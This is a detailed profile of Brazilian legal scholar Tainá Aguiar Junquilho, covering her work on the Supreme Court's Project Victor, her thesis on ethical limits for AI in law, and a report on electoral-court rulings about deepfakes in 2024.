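# Tainá Aguiar Junquilho: legal scholar of artificial intelligence in Brazil

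## Education, posts and the route to AI law

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho is a Brazilian lawyer and legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), especially its use in the courts. She teaches law, innovation and technology at the Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa (IDP) in Brasília and co-coordinates its Laboratory of Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (LIA). Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Junquilho has contributed to the debate around the bill with a doctoral thesis on ethical limits, a report on how electoral courts ruled on deepfakes, and advice to the Senate on AI in the Civil Code. Before any of these, she helped build an AI system for Brazil's Supreme Court.

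Several Brazilian institutions recur in her work. Brazil has state and federal courts and specialised branches such as the labour and electoral courts. The Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), has the last word on the constitution. Regional electoral courts (TREs) rule on election disputes, with the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) above them. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) oversees the administration of the courts and sets rules for their use of AI, most notably Resolution 615/2025, which the São Paulo state court lists in a bulletin on the subject (TJSP, 2025). Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to request review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. The ANPD is the national data protection authority.

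### From procedural law to AI

Junquilho came to AI through procedural law, the rules for how cases move through the courts. She took her master's in that field at the Federal University of Espírito Santo (UFES), according to her author note in Junquilho and Maia Filho's *Inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2021). An earlier note, in Maia Filho and Junquilho's *Projeto Victor* (2018), lists a postgraduate course in public treasury litigation at FDV, a law school in Vitória. Neither note includes her first degree or the date and subject of her master's dissertation.

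An article that Junquilho published with Geovany Jeveaux in 2016, on adapting the theory of precedent to Brazil, helps to explain her move to AI law. Under precedent, earlier rulings guide later ones, so that courts decide like cases alike. Two years later, Maia Filho and Junquilho used the article to support a step in their argument about AI. They reasoned that the STF receives identical disputes in bulk and that equality before the law requires the same answer for each. This repetitive work suits machine learning, they argued, and giving some of it to software would leave the justices more time for hard cases.

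By then she was a doctoral student at the University of Brasília (UnB). Cláudia Rosane Roesler supervised her thesis, *Aplicação de inteligência artificial ao direito* (2022), and Ana Cláudia Farranha co-supervised it. JusPodivm published Junquilho's book *Inteligência Artificial no Direito* the same year.

### Project Victor

She also first encountered AI in practice at UnB. The STF had asked the university to develop a system to help its staff sort incoming appeals. The project was named after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice in the 1960s who had organised the Court's case law into short numbered statements. Its researchers came from UnB's law, software engineering and computer science courses.

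The sorting problem comes from a filter on appeals. An extraordinary appeal brings a constitutional question from an ordinary lawsuit to the STF. The question must have "general repercussion", meaning that it matters socially, politically, economically or legally beyond the interests of the two parties. A 2004 constitutional amendment created this requirement. The STF keeps a numbered list of such questions, which it calls themes. Theme 6 concerns the state's duty to supply expensive medicine to seriously ill people who cannot pay for it, and theme 548 concerns its duty to provide nursery places. When a new appeal arrives, someone has to work out whether it belongs to a theme on the list.

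Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) received 103,506 new cases in 2017. *Document type classification for Brazil's supreme court using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Correia da Silva, Braz and colleagues, 2018) reports the STF's estimate that analysing the roughly 42,000 cases from half a year would take its staff 22,000 hours, or about half an hour per case. Most cases arrived as PDF volumes with many documents run together and no index, and some volumes ended mid-document.

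The project team divided the task into steps, which an appeal would go through in this order:

1. The software checks each page of the file. Where a page is a scan, or its embedded text is too poor to use, the software runs optical character recognition, which turns the image into text. Stamps, stains and handwriting make this harder than it sounds.
2. It cleans the text. It drops special characters, cuts words down to their stems and replaces each citation of a statute with a standard label, so that the same law always looks the same to the model.
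3. A neural network identifies the documents that matter most. STF staff relied on five: the first-instance judgment, the appeal court's judgment, the order on whether the appeal is admissible, the extraordinary appeal itself and the further appeal that a party can bring if the lower court blocks it. Everything else goes into a sixth group.
4. Other models then estimate how likely it is that the appeal belongs to each of the 27 themes that reached the Court most often.

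People make the final decision on general repercussion. Maia Filho and Junquilho state that the algorithm was meant only to organise the material so that those who analyse the appeals could spot the relevant theme faster and more consistently.

For the document-sorting step, four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand. The engineers trained the network on 70% of them, used 20% to tune it and kept 10% for the final test, in which it classified 90.35% of documents correctly. That is a good result for a simple model, though the test set held only about 700 documents. The project's data later grew much larger, and *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of more than 45,000 appeals, with about 4.6 million pages.

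Matching appeals to themes was harder and required more work from the team's lawyers. They sorted the 27 themes into six subject areas, such as civil procedure and social security. Then they read and reread appeals that STF staff had already classified, looking for words that distinguished one theme from another. Colleagues reviewed the keywords, and the engineers compared them with patterns their models had found independently. Narrow themes were easier to handle. Theme 951, on a particular pay adjustment for federal employees, hardly overlaps with any other. But theme 339, on the duty of courts to give reasons for their decisions, can come up in almost any lawsuit, and an appeal that raises it often fits several other themes as well, so the engineers had to use methods that allow more than one label per case.

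In August 2018 Cármen Lúcia, then president of the STF, put the system's precision in sorting at 84%. Three years later Junquilho and Maia Filho reported a score of 0.927 and took it to mean that the results were close to perfect. The two figures are hard to compare because the later one is an F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of correct labels that the model finds. A single score also does not show differences between easy and hard themes, which matter given what the team had learned about theme 339. The 27 themes made up about 60% of those that the Court regularly identified, so a system trained only on them could not identify the rest.

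It is unclear how much of this work Junquilho did herself. Correia da Silva and colleagues list her among seven authors from UnB's law faculty, which is firm evidence that she was on the team. However, they do not name the four lawyers who labelled the documents, and the 2021 article describes the lawyers' work collectively. In her thesis, she thanks colleagues from the project and from Neoway, a data company. This suggests some working connection with Neoway, but she mentions no post or dates, so the acknowledgement does not establish that she had a job there.

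### What she and Maia Filho drew from it

Junquilho wrote both articles on Victor with Mamede Said Maia Filho, who was director of UnB's law faculty in 2018 and another member of the project team. In the first, they mainly argue for using AI in the courts. Brazil ended 2016 with 79.7 million pending cases. The courts closed 29.4 million cases that year, but the same number came in. Electronic filing on its own had not cleared the backlog. Maia Filho and Junquilho expected machine learning to shorten proceedings and help courts treat similar cases more equally, and they hoped that appeal courts around the country would take up what the STF had started.

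They also warned of bias from programming or data, careless handling of personal information, and a 1993 public procurement law poorly suited to innovation projects. They wrote that regulation should not wait, even though nobody yet had enough experience to judge the risks and benefits impartially. The article spends much less space on these concerns than on what AI could achieve, and most of the benefits it describes are forecasts, because Victor was still in its initial phase when the article was published.

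The 2021 article puts much more weight on openness. Junquilho and Maia Filho argue that when a public body uses AI, citizens need to know what the system is for, what data went into it and what results it gave, because otherwise they cannot hold anyone to account. Partly to meet that standard, the article sets out the method stage by stage. It also reports that the team had difficulty because Brazilian courts ran at least six different electronic case systems, some courts used more than one at once, and files from different systems did not match. Junquilho and Maia Filho conclude that a country that wants AI in its courts should first invest in organizing its court data.

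They also published counts of the appeals behind the 27 themes, from April 2017 to April 2019. Procedural complaints were the most common, with 12,166 cases, followed by social security with 4,006. The article's total is 22,600 cases, but its counts for each theme add up to only 9,100, and the table lists 28 themes rather than 27. The ranking of subject areas may well hold, but the individual counts are too unreliable to quote.

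A larger gap concerns Victor's effect on the Court. Inazawa, Hartmann and colleagues wrote in *Victor Project* (2019) that the STF had implemented the tool, and according to the 2021 article, it "certainly" contributed to the Court's improved handling of general repercussion in 2020. The article gives no before-and-after comparison to support this. New cases also fell that year, to 75,137, which would have eased the pressure even without the software. Its two authors had worked on the project, so an outside evaluation of hours saved or errors made would be stronger evidence than their own assessment.

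### Teaching, LIA and legal practice

Junquilho was teaching at IDP by January 2024. LIA IDP's call for new researchers, *Chamada pública para seleção de novos pesquisadores(as)* (2024), dated 24 January, describes her and Laura Schertel Mendes as IDP professors and the laboratory's academic coordinators. It gives no starting date for either. The call offered ten research places, three of them for women and Black applicants. Later that year the laboratory had 22 members, counting researchers, leaders of research lines and consultants, according to *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon and colleagues, 2024), a report on deepfakes that Junquilho helped to organise and write.

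LIA studies how AI affects society and how the law might govern it. Its members meet to discuss new developments and case studies, and they publish academic articles as well as technical reports for general readers. Publications listed on LIA IDP's website include a survey of regulatory trends around the world, a study of AI risks in the Brazilian judiciary, a submission to the ANPD on regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision) and a 2026 report on elections and digital platforms. The study of the judiciary continues the work on AI in the courts that Junquilho began with Victor.

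The laboratory is part of a larger IDP centre, the Centro de Direito, Internet e Sociedade (CEDIS), which Mendes coordinates with Victor Oliveira Fernandes. CEDIS works on fundamental rights online, including privacy, data protection and freedom of expression, and also covers competition and innovation. According to IDP's *Projetos CEDIS* page, the centre runs a technical chamber on innovation with the São Paulo industry federation, FIESP.

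Ethics4AI, which contributed to the deepfake report, is a separate group that IDP runs with Mackenzie in São Paulo. According to IDP's *Ethics4AI* page, members read and discuss books and articles on trustworthy AI, then turn the discussions into guides and online publications in Portuguese. Their topics include judges' use of AI and how to detect and correct discriminatory bias in algorithms. The group also tries to bring academics together with people from government, business and civil society.

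Junquilho often collaborates with Mendes. Besides running LIA together, the two wrote a chapter on AI, democracy and the public sphere for the collection *Direito e Tecnologia*.

Much less is public about Junquilho's work outside the university. She called herself a lawyer (*advogada*) in her 2018 author note and in undated slides she prepared for the Senate, but named no firm, client or case in either. In the slides she also describes herself as a consultant to SentelIA, but does not explain what SentelIA does or what she advises it on.

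## The doctoral study of ethical limits on AI in law

Researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas counted 64 AI projects, including Project Victor, in use or under development in 47 Brazilian courts. In her doctoral thesis, Junquilho draws on their survey to describe the projects. Many grouped similar appeals or drafted routine orders. The labour court in Rio de Janeiro was working on models to predict whether a judgment would survive an appeal. Junquilho had trouble finding public information about the projects and took this as a sign that the courts were not open enough about them.

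In her thesis, Junquilho asks which ethical parameters can guide the development of AI for law. She expected to find a minimum set and looked for it in academic articles, two sets of guidelines for courts and interviews with 11 people. Her book based on the research, *Inteligência Artificial no Direito: limites éticos*, has the same chapters and is 208 pages long.

She mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, especially neural networks. Machine learning software picks up patterns from past examples. She left out general AI, a system that could do anything a person can, because she considered it still distant in 2022. The thesis predates ChatGPT and has one paragraph on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

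### A right to ethical AI

Junquilho starts from the premise that people have a fundamental right to demand ethical AI. She argues that humans control AI because they choose the data, the team and the funding, and decide whether the results are good enough. An AI system is therefore not neutral, and someone can answer for what it does. She adds that the technology is important and carries high risks, including threats to democracy and privacy and the reinforcement of prejudice. She concludes that the law should treat ethical design as a fundamental right.

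The last step needs more argument. Serious risks are a good reason to regulate, but they do not create a constitutional right, and she does not name an article of the Constitution that contains one. Her case is stronger for the courts, where she can point to existing guarantees. Judges must give reasons for their decisions, and parties must be able to answer the case against them and to appeal, all of which is harder when a court uses a tool that nobody can explain.

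She lists six main problems for the courts: the use of personal data from case files, bias, opacity, poor public information about projects, the mechanical application of past rulings to cases they do not fit, and the loss of jobs and human contact. She mentions deepfakes in online hearings in a footnote but leaves them off the list because she considers them a future threat.

### Counting words in the literature

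For the academic input, Junquilho searched Web of Science, a large database of journal articles, for work from 2017 to 2021. She ran three searches in English:

- "Ethics" and "artificial intelligence" gave 661 articles, of which she could download 503.
- "Artificial intelligence", "decision making" and "law" gave 121, of which she could download 73.
- "Artificial intelligence", "principle" and "law" gave 85, of which she could download 61.

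She then used Orange, a data-mining program, to find the most frequent words in the full texts and keywords. Medicine was the most common field in the general search, and criminal law stood out in the legal searches. Words such as "bias", "privacy" and "black box" came up often, as did the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. In the first legal search, the recurring principles were transparency, accountability, equity, responsibility and sustainability. "Explainable" was a frequent keyword in the general search.

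Junquilho reads these counts as a consensus on principles, but they show only which problems researchers were writing about. An article that attacks transparency rules counts towards "transparency" as much as one that defends them. Two of the searches also included "ethics" or "principle", so they favoured articles that discuss principles. About 40% of the articles from the first legal search are missing because she could not download them. A single database searched in English is also a poor guide to the Brazilian debate, which she considered thin.

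### The European charter and Resolution 332

The second input is a comparison of two documents written specifically for courts. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. The CNJ took inspiration from the charter for Resolution 332/2020, its first rules on AI in Brazilian courts. The thesis wrongly cites the charter as an EU text. CEPEJ belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The mistake matters somewhat because the EU can make binding law for its members, while the charter is only guidance.

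| | European charter (2018) | CNJ Resolution 332/2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Public and private developers, and those who regulate or audit their tools | AI projects in Brazil's judiciary, including those already under way |
| Shared principles | Fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, user control | The same, with further chapters on governance and accountability |
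| Criminal law | Profiling only with "the most extreme reservations" | Use "should not be encouraged", with exceptions |
| Breaches | No sanctions | Inquiry and punishment, with no procedure set out |
| Practical help | A study of AI in courts, a glossary and a checklist | Definitions, and a shared platform called Sinapses where courts deposit their models |

Junquilho considers both documents useful but too general. She has four main objections to the Brazilian one.

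Her first is about the approval of models. Under the Resolution, a court must check a model for discriminatory bias before using it. If the court finds bias, it must correct the model or, where that is impossible, withdraw it and record why. But the Resolution gives no method for the check. It also applies to models that courts built before 2020 but does not explain how courts should approve them.

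The thesis also discusses COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants. According to Junquilho, ProPublica could do the analysis only for Broward County in Florida, where it had obtained two years of data. A court that wants to test for bias needs similar access to data, as well as time and staff.

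She also finds the wording on criminal law unclear. Article 23 says that the use of AI models in criminal matters should not be encouraged, and she asks whether courts may still use them as long as they do it quietly. The article makes exceptions for calculating sentences and limitation periods, checking for repeat offending and sorting case files. A model that checks for repeat offending must not point to a harsher conclusion than the judge would have reached without it. This is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what the judge would otherwise have decided.

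Article 26 provides for an inquiry into breaches and punishment of those responsible. Junquilho objects that it does not specify the procedure, the type of liability or who would impose the punishment.

Her last objection is that there are no appeal rules for decisions made with the help of AI. The Resolution requires a "satisfactory" explanation, auditable by a human authority, of any decision that a model proposes, but it does not define "satisfactory". Junquilho asks whether Article 20 of the LGPD would let people challenge such rulings. Article 20 probably would not apply to most of them, since it covers solely automated decisions and the tools in Brazilian courts mostly assist people who then decide. She is right that procedural law should address this, though that is a job more for Congress than for the CNJ.

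### What the CNJ changed in 2025

The CNJ updated its rules after the thesis came out. It set up a working group on generative AI in November 2023 and held a public hearing in September 2024, according to the version of the new resolution approved on 18 February 2025 (CNJ, 2025). The final text, CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), cites in its opening recitals the rapid development of large language models, which the thesis had hardly discussed.

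Resolution 615 sorts uses of AI into risk classes, requires impact assessments and adds rules for generative AI. It also creates a national committee on AI in the judiciary. According to Itabira Online, a local news site, the committee has 15 members, including representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders, and can revise the risk classes. These changes partly meet Junquilho's first objection, because courts now have a process for judging a model's risks and a body that oversees the classification.

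The new rules are also more specific about sensitive uses. The list of high-risk uses in CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) includes profiling people's behaviour, with some exceptions, and weighing evidence in contested cases, both of which matter in criminal trials. Naming specific activities gives courts clearer guidance than telling them not to encourage AI, although labelling a use high-risk does not ban it.

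Resolving her objections about sanctions and appeals requires a procedure for punishing breaches and a way for litigants to challenge rulings, which risk classes and a committee do not provide by themselves.

### Eleven interviews

For the third input, Junquilho interviewed people from three groups for about an hour each. The technologists were a researcher from UnB's AI laboratory, a member of the innovation laboratory at the federal appeal court TRF3, and a computer scientist on TikTok's safety advisory council in Brazil. The judges were a first-instance judge, a state appeal judge and the presidents of the STF and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ). The social scientists were two law professors, one of them a member of the ANPD, and two sociologists.

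Everyone agreed that making opaque AI systems transparent was urgent, but they were uneasy because they did not know how to do it. The ANPD member thought that publishing source code would do little, because machine learning systems can change and most people cannot read code. She preferred explanations of the criteria and procedures behind a decision. The TRF3 technologist wondered what would satisfy people, and whether it would be enough to know that a different input would have led to a different decision. Junquilho concludes that the social sciences have to work out what counts as a good explanation, and that mathematics alone cannot do it.

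Two practical obstacles came up. Companies protect their systems as trade secrets, which makes outside audits difficult, and the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. The UnB researcher suggested talking about a model's accuracy instead of its explainability. That may be enough for a tool that sorts documents, as Victor does. But if a tool helps to decide a case, the court still owes the losing party reasons for that particular ruling, which a high success rate in other cases does not provide.

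The same researcher called bias "ready-made lemonade" and said that a model that learns from past rulings can reveal prejudice in them, which people can then choose to correct. The TRF3 technologist was more cautious. He said an engineer has no authority to tell a judge that a decision is discriminatory, and can at most stop the software from spreading one judge's prejudices to another. The computer scientist objected to treating bias as a technical problem at all, because the patterns come from society.

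The ANPD member explained why cleaning the data is not enough. Training data may represent some groups poorly, and other variables may act as proxies for a characteristic such as race after engineers remove it. Even a model without either fault can affect some groups more than others, and society then has to decide which differences in treatment are unacceptable.

Junquilho accepts that AI can expose bias, but does not accept that it can fix bias without political and cultural change. To support the first point, she cites a study by the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, which found that criminal chambers of the São Paulo state court differ widely in how often they change decisions on appeal. She takes this as evidence that impartial justice is a myth. The finding is good evidence that outcomes depend on which chamber hears the appeal, but it does not show discrimination against any group,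 because that would require data on the defendants.

The judges were the most enthusiastic about prediction. The STF's president said that predictive analysis and the grouping of repeated claims help the Court treat like cases alike, which was also the main argument in Junquilho's first article on Victor. The state appeal judge went further and suggested that claimants could have to show why their case differs from one already decided. That would save time, but it would put the burden on the party who may know least about how the software grouped the cases.

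The thesis also discusses what happens when only one side can afford predictions. Some labour courts refused to approve settlements between Uber and drivers, citing "fraud by means of algorithms", and recognised an employment relationship. In one case the parties had filed the settlement less than 24 hours before judgment. A company that can predict a defeat may settle that case, so that only favourable cases produce precedents. Junquilho therefore wants both sides to have fair access to such predictions.

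All the interviewees opposed letting AI make decisions in any area of law without human supervision. The first-instance judge gave the example of a witness whose manner of speaking completely changes her impression of the facts. But the thesis does not specify how thorough the human review should be, and a judge who approves drafts in bulk would offer little protection.

**Personal data.** The first-instance judge recalled a benefits claimant with HIV who did not want her to ask about it at the hearing, because the witnesses would find out. Files like this one could become training data. The TRF3 technologist said that deleting sensitive data is not always the answer, because it can remove groups such as children from the data altogether. Most interviewees were unsure how to apply the LGPD to court files, but one of the law professors thought the law already set sufficient limits.

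### From three inputs to six principles

In chapter 5, Junquilho uses triangulation to compare the three inputs. She finds the same worries about privacy, bias and opacity in all of them, and the same six principles in the literature and the guidelines: transparency, responsibility, equity, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Their initials in Portuguese form the acronym TREPES. Her hypothesis held only in part, because she had been looking for an ethical minimum for law and the one she found applies to AI in every field.

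The thesis does not support its list of six principles consistently. Earlier, she treats responsibility and accountability as a single principle, using the Portuguese terms for both to translate the English word "accountability". She also treats explainability and transparency as overlapping. She says that the guidelines cover all six principles, but her table comparing the guidelines has no row for sustainability.

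Her triangulation is less convincing because its sources are not independent. The CNJ modelled its Resolution partly on the European charter, so their agreement is unsurprising. She asked interviewees directly about personal data, transparency and bias, and sorted their answers partly by concepts from the literature, so some of the agreement came from the study's design.

Eleven interviews are also too few to show how common a view is among judges or engineers. The presidents of the STF and STJ led courts with AI projects of their own, so their praise for the technology carries limited weight. None of the interviewees spoke as a practising lawyer, public defender or litigant. The computer scientist complained that debates about regulation do not reach the people AI affects most, and the thesis has the same gap. The interviews are still the most useful part of the study, because they show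 where people with direct experience struggle to apply a principle.

### Why she wants binding law

The interviews also support her main recommendation. People in all three groups told her there were plenty of principles but few enforceable rules. One sociologist knew of no company that opposed ethical AI but many that opposed regulation. Some developers wanted clearer rules too, because they did not know what they would be liable for.

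Junquilho proposes "regulated self-regulation", a term she takes from the legal scholar Juliano Maranhão. Congress would pass a binding general law that sets minimum standards, assigns liability and provides for oversight. Bodies such as the CNJ would then write rules for their own sectors and classify uses by risk. The proposal is partly a response to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to know at first, and by the time they are clear, people depend on it and resist regulation. Sector rules are easier to revise than a statute. The plan's weakness is that it leaves the details to the sector bodies, even though she found such details missing from Resolution 332.

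She thought Brazil's existing initiatives were inadequate. In her view, the national AI strategy that the science ministry issued in 2021 came late, defined AI imprecisely and had no targets or concrete programmes. The public consultation had drawn 908 contributions, but she saw little sign that the ministry had used them.

She also criticized Bill 21/2020, a general AI bill that the Chamber of Deputies passed under an urgent procedure. She thought such a complex subject needed longer debate and that the bill was too generic, with no clear rules on liability or levels of risk. The Senate had by then appointed a committee of jurists to study the matter further, and later passed a different text, Bill 2338/2023.

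For each project, she recommends full documentation, impact reports, regular audits and security tests, and an ethics council. The book adds GU.IA-Jus, a guide to applying AI in justice systems. It starts on page 201 of 208, so it is only a few pages long. This fits her point in the thesis that a guide to ethical AI has to be realistic and easy to follow or it will lose its effect.

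## The report on deepfake rulings in the 2024 elections

In 2024, two years after Junquilho's thesis treated deepfakes as a future threat, Brazil held municipal elections under its first rules on AI in campaigns. She helped study how the courts applied those rules for *Construindo Consensos* ("Building Consensus"), a 57-page report from LIA and Ethics4AI. She organised the report with Marilda de Paula Silveira, Lucia Maria Teixeira Ferreira, Laura Schertel Mendes and André Gualtieri de Oliveira, and is one of its 17 authors. The chapters are unsigned, so the findings can only be attributed to the team as a whole.

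### The rule and its ambiguity

The TSE approved Resolution 23.732 on 27 February 2024, amending its 2019 rules on campaign advertising. The parts on AI work as follows:

- Campaigns may use AI but must tell voters clearly that the content is synthetic or altered, and which technology they used. An audio message needs this notice at the start, and a still image needs a watermark.
- Campaigns may not use chatbots or avatars to simulate a conversation with a candidate or another real person.
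- Article 9-C bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false or out-of-context facts and could harm the balance or integrity of the election. Its first paragraph bans deepfakes.
- Platforms must immediately remove content that breaks these rules, on their own initiative or under a court order.

The article defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video, digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The ban applies whether the content hurts or helps a candidate, and even if the person shown has agreed to it.

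Caballero and colleagues point out that the word "para" ("in order to") narrows the ban, so synthetic content made for other purposes remains legal if the campaign labels it. It is less clear whether the ban applies only to content that could harm the election. The opening text of Article 9-C sets that condition, but the paragraph on deepfakes does not repeat it. Brazilian drafters normally use a paragraph to complement or qualify the opening text of an article, so a judge can reasonably apply the condition to deepfakes too. But the ban also covers favourable and authorised content, so it looks broader than a ban on harmful deception.

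The TSE's own public guidance, which the team reproduces, made this less clear. It described the ban as covering videos, photos and audio made to spread false content about candidates or the election, but the paragraph on deepfakes does not mention photos or that purpose.

### What the team counted

The team searched for "deepfake" and "deep fake", singular and plural, in the TSE's database of rulings and in Jusbrasil, a private legal database. They used both databases because the TSE's had inconsistencies. The search closed on 19 September 2024 and found 57 rulings from the regional electoral courts. One was sealed, so they examined the other 56.

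| What the team counted | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| When the content appeared | 51 before the official campaign, 2 during it, 4 unknown or not applicable | 57 |
| Whether the court treated it as electoral | 34 yes, 14 no, 9 not applicable | 57 |
| Whether the case involved messaging apps | 22 yes, 27 no (later in the report, 21 yes) | 49 |
| Rulings based on Articles 9, 9-A, 9-C or 9-H | 22 | 56 |

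The annex, a spreadsheet with a row for each ruling, shows that the sample is weaker than these totals suggest. The team coded only 32 of the 57 rulings as being about deepfakes or AI, and 23 as not. Some were included only because someone had used the word "deepfake". In a Goiás case about a cartoon, for example, a party complained that the local judge had made WhatsApp a no man's land where people could post deepfakes. Another ruling was an administrative decision in Tocantins that allowed a judge to concentrate on electoral work. The published spreadsheet still has a comment beside it from a team member who did not understand why the case was included.

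One dispute in Uberlândia also has three rows, and two others have two each, which leaves at most 28 separate disputes about deepfakes or AI. These cases show that courts disagreed, but there are too few of them to show how common each view was.

### One video in Uberlândia

The Uberlândia case shows how broadly the ban can apply. A candidate for deputy mayor posted an AI-generated video of himself and his late grandfather, a four-term mayor of the city, embracing. The video marked the grandfather's birthday and carried a notice that it was made with AI. It appeared before the official campaign began on 16 August.

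In that earlier period, would-be candidates may mention their plans and praise themselves as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. The video did not ask for votes. A coalition called Uberlândia pra Frente nevertheless challenged a decision by the local electoral judge in the regional court of Minas Gerais. On 13 August the regional judge ordered the video's immediate removal, and the court confirmed her order on 22 August.

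The court reasoned that the video was a deepfake because it used an altered image of a dead person. Article 9-C bans deepfakes that favour a candidate as well as those that harm one. Under Article 3-A, electoral content also counts as unlawful early campaigning if it uses a means that is banned during the campaign, so the court did not need to find a request for votes. The AI notice did not make the video lawful, since the ban has no exception for labelled deepfakes. The court held that these rules applied even if the video had misled nobody and had not affected the race.

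In September the court also upheld fines of R$5,000 each for the candidate and another defendant. The regional court did not admit their appeal to the TSE. They challenged that decision, and the case was still pending when the team recorded it.

In July the São Paulo court had ruled very differently on a video by Tabata Amaral, who was about to run for mayor. The video put the face of the sitting mayor, Ricardo Nunes, on Ryan Gosling's character Ken in a scene from the film *Barbie*. Nunes's party, the MDB, asked the court to act against it. The judges unanimously refused, because the video did not ask people to vote for or against anyone and nobody could believe the scene was real. They held that it was political criticism and not a deepfake.

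The Minas Gerais ruling is closer to the wording of Article 9-C, since the Ken video replaced the image of a living person and the definition does not require the result to be convincing. The São Paulo ruling better fits the aim of preventing deception and leaves room for satire, but it requires judges to guess what voters will believe. Caballero and colleagues ask the TSE to settle whether the ban requires potential for harm, and do not choose between the two readings themselves.

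### Where else the courts disagreed

Even courts that required realism tested for it differently. The Mato Grosso do Sul court held that a computer-generated voice mocking potholes was not enough for a video to count as a deepfake. The Rio Grande do Sul court, in a case about a montage of two politicians as clowns, held that crude work made without AI was not a deepfake, although the definition in Article 9-C mentions only digital generation or manipulation, not AI. The Pernambuco court found that a video was a deepfake because it made it seem that a legislature had booed a would-be mayor. The court reached this finding without expert evidence, by comparing the video with another version.

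A court may penalize someone for a post even if it finds that the post is not a deepfake. In Arapongas, Paraná, a video showed a rival as a puppet. The court called the image a crude montage and rejected the deepfake claim, but still imposed a fine of R$5,000 because it found that the video attacked the rival and in effect asked for votes.

Some cases ended earlier because the court considered the content "electorally indifferent", meaning that it had no direct or indirect connection to the contest. Electoral courts have no power over such content. An example is a billboard congratulating a would-be mayor, provided it does not ask for votes or promote his plans. Caballero and colleagues trace the concept to a 2018 TSE ruling and call it a "master key" to the limits of the courts' power. They found that about 25% of rulings treated the content as non-electoral and took this as a sign that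 the category was expanding. However, they have no earlier figure for comparison, and they coded half of those 14 rulings as not being about deepfakes or AI.

Private groups caused more trouble. The TSE's earlier case law generally protects messages in restricted WhatsApp groups because they reach few people, unless there is evidence that they could spread. The regional courts drew the line in different places:

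- In Serra Talhada, Pernambuco, someone had edited a politician's words so that he seemed to criticise the ex-mayor he supported. The court held that groups with 308 members in total were enough for the video to spread.
- In Rio Verde, Goiás, a cartoon in a group of 108 people was not early campaigning. The court compared the group with an electorate of more than 150,000.
- In Pescaria Brava, Santa Catarina, a group had 918 members, about a tenth of the town's population. The court still found no potential to go viral, because the content had stayed in one group. The complainant had also failed to prove who made it.
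- In another Santa Catarina case, AI had put false and damaging words in a candidate's mouth. The court accepted this but imposed no penalty, because the video had circulated in a private group.

The report concludes that the potential to go viral was crucial in all 21 messaging cases, but its annex lists only seven in which the court highlighted that potential. Some of the other rulings depended on the group being private, which is a related point, but other cases failed for lack of proof.

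The report's conclusions understate the problem of proof. In at least five of the rulings on deepfakes or AI, the outcome was due at least partly to weak evidence of who had made or shared the content, or of whether it was authentic. In Uraí, Paraná, a video attacked the mayor in an imitation of the voice of William Bonner, a well-known news presenter. The court rejected the complaint because screenshots did not reliably identify who had shared the video, a result that a clearer definition of a deepfake would not have changed.

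The team thinks the same difficulty may help explain why it found no rulings on sexual deepfakes, even though the press had reported several cases involving women candidates. A complaint about unlawful advertising must include evidence that identifies who was responsible or shows that the candidate who benefited knew about it. Victims may also fear further threats or damage to their campaigns. Amaral reported fake nude images of herself as a crime, and a search of electoral rulings would not find that kind of complaint. The report proposes using an existing internet law that can make platforms liable if they fail to remove nude images after the victim notifies them. It also proposes specific rules on sexual deepfakes.

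The report shows more disagreement than consensus among the courts. Caballero and colleagues write that some courts allowed deepfakes that contained neither a request for votes nor disinformation, some banned all deepfakes, and others considered the degree of manipulation and the context. They call for a uniform definition and clearer guidelines.

### What the sample misses

Local judges are the first to decide advertising complaints in municipal elections, so the report leaves out every dispute that nobody appealed. It also misses rulings that describe a fake video without using the word "deepfake". The search ended more than two weeks before the first round on 6 October. Only two of the rulings concerned content from the official campaign, and the team coded neither as about deepfakes or AI, so the report is mostly about the pre-campaign. Macedo's *A judicialização do uso de deep fakes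 nas eleições no Brasil* (2025), a master's dissertation at IDP supervised by Silveira, covered a longer period, from 2018 to 2024, and included the TSE.

Court rulings also do not measure how much campaigns used AI. For *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024), the AI Observatory in Elections monitored and searched digital platforms for uses of AI by campaigns and citizens. This method can find labelled, harmless or unnoticed content that never leads to a lawsuit, but only if researchers can see it. In *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024), DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ tested several ways of finding electoral deepfakes and warned that their spread would be difficult to measure. Without a reliable total, 28 disputes could mean that deepfakes were rare or that most never reached a regional court.

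### From court rulings to platform duties

The 2024 report also covers Article 9-D, which requires platforms to remove election disinformation and prevent its spread. They must offer complaint channels, adjust their recommendation systems and, in election years, assess the risks their services pose. Caballero and colleagues saw strong signs that the TSE lacked the sanctions and procedures to enforce these duties.

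Junquilho and Mendes, who also wrote a chapter together on AI, democracy and the public sphere, worked together on *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026), a 287-page LIA book about elections. Junquilho is one of its seven coordinators and one of its 19 authors, and she wrote the introductory part with the other coordinators.

In that part, they propose "co-regulation", in which the electoral courts set the goals and limits and platforms choose the technical means, under public supervision. This resembles the "regulated self-regulation" of Junquilho's thesis, but the supervision is more concrete. Complaint channels, for example, should have clear deadlines, and auditors should be able to check the number of complaints, the response times and the action taken.

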